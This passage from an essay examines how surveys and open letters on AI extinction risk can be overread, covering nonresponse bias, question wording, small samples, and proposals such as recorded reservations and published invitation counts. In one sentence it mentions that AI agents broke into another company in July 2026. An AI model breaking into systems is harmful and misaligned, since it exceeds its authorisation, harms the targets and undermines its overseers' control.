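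However, nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply. About 760 researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The true share of invited people who would give such a chance could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer would have given less, to 96 per cent, if they would all have given at least that much. The lower figure is about the same as the share of employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The reliability of the result depends on whether worried researchers were more likely than others to answer, not on the size of the survey.

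If they were one and a half times as likely to answer as the others, the 51 per cent in the survey would correspond to about 41 per cent of all the researchers invited. If they were six times as likely, the same ratio as between the invented high and low groups' chances of signing the minimal text, the figure would be only about 15 per cent.

AI Impacts has some evidence that the difference is small. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about this a little or very little gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about extinction. AI Impacts also found that women were less likely than men to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but there were too few women in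 the field for this to change the totals much. The response rate has fallen since 2023, so these checks apply less surely to the newer figures.

The answers also depend on the wording of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the extinction question influenced the answers. In the newer survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date moved to 2098.

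Surveys can be overread in much the same way as letters. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a November report by the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median view among these researchers is something like a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". But the researchers had given a single number for extinction and permanent loss of power together. Someone who answered 10 per cent might put extinction at 9 and loss of power at 1, or the other way round. Scientific American described a similar simplification in headlines about the 2023 survey.

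In the survey, AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a slower pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a faster one. A letter asking for a slowdown could not have shown this split, because it would have collected names only from the first group. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, so a letter asking for that could truthfully have claimed that most respondents agreed.

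The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Those staff are the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The survey and the letter therefore cover rather different groups, and neither can be used to correct the other.

Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for a response rate of 4 per cent. The two results can both be accurate, because a researcher can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which she is certain to see this year.

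Cybernews, a news site, ran a smaller and more recent online survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. More than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

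Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same survey, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The figures add up to about 55 per cent. With only 103 respondents, chance could move that by nearly ten points in either direction, even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from the whole field. The result fairly describes those 103 people, but it isn't good evidence that most AI researchers agree. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many researchers Cybernews invited and who declined.

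Comparing this figure with the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 can't show whether opinion has shifted, because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. It may have shifted, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 and many researchers must have thought about that.

### How organisers could tell readers more

The comments that signers of "Pacing the Frontier" published beside their names are an easy improvement. They can also reach people who never look at the list. Gold, for example, quoted one by John Schulman, who wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. His comment is much more specific than anything in the letter. But only about 6 per cent of signers had commented, and readers can't assume that the rest agree with those comments.

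The organisers could also have asked every signer whether AI development should slow down now, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the options. Answering would have taken a few seconds. If 200 people had ticked yes and 700 no, CNN would have found its headline harder to justify. The answers would have described only the signers' views, and some people might have refused to sign if they had to answer.

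Organisers could also offer a strong text alongside the minimal one. In the first invented population, the strong text got 95 names. In the second, where half as many experts have a high credence, it would get 60 at the same signing rates. The minimal text gets 290 names in both populations, so readers would need the strong text to see the difference.

If each person published a probability instead, the numbers would be comparable only if everyone answered the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some examples. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose Williams thinks there is an even chance of regulation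 or a slowdown, which would reduce the risk to 10 per cent. His overall figure would then be 40 per cent, lower than Irving's.

The people who volunteer numbers are also unusual. Irving gave his in a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, held with current and former staff of leading AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put his figure at 10 per cent or more and called it absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the interviewees don't represent company staff in general. Palisade found them through its own contacts, most who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, and many worked on safety.

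*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties. For it, two research groups at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see how the others reasoned, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Because the ratings were anonymous, an expert at an AI company could rate a risk highly without the press linking that rating to her employer.

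The panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, which one very bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. The panel's judgement is therefore less close to the 2023 statement than it sounds, and reporting the probabilities helps only if journalists also report the question the panel was asked.

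The study is better at showing where the experts differ. When the researchers asked each expert for her three main concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. The same 272 people could probably all have signed a sentence saying that the risks of AI deserve urgent attention, and readers could not have told from it how little they agreed on which risks those were.

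Another remedy is to record dissent, as the IPCC does when its authors can't reconcile a valid view with the consensus. Organisers of open letters could let signatories do what judges do when they agree with a court's decision but write separately to reject its reasons. Vardi could have signed the pause letter as "supporting public attention to this subject, but not the claims about digital minds". If Schneier had noticed the word "extinction" in the statement he signed, he could have added that he didn't think AI would cause it.

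Opponents would quote any reservations, and newspapers might report a quarrel instead of a warning, so an organiser with one chance to get a minister's attention may reasonably decide not to invite them. But if signers could add a reservation easily, and usually did when they had one, readers could apply Grice's rule again and take a name with no reservation next to it as decent evidence that the signer agreed with the whole text. For now it is weak evidence, since most people leave optional boxes empty whatever they think.

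To judge how many experts refused to sign, a reader would also need the organisers to publish how many people they asked. In the invented example, "290 of the 1,000 experts we contacted have signed" gives a very different impression from "290 experts have signed". Organisers who want their list to look impressive therefore have a reason to leave out the 1,000.
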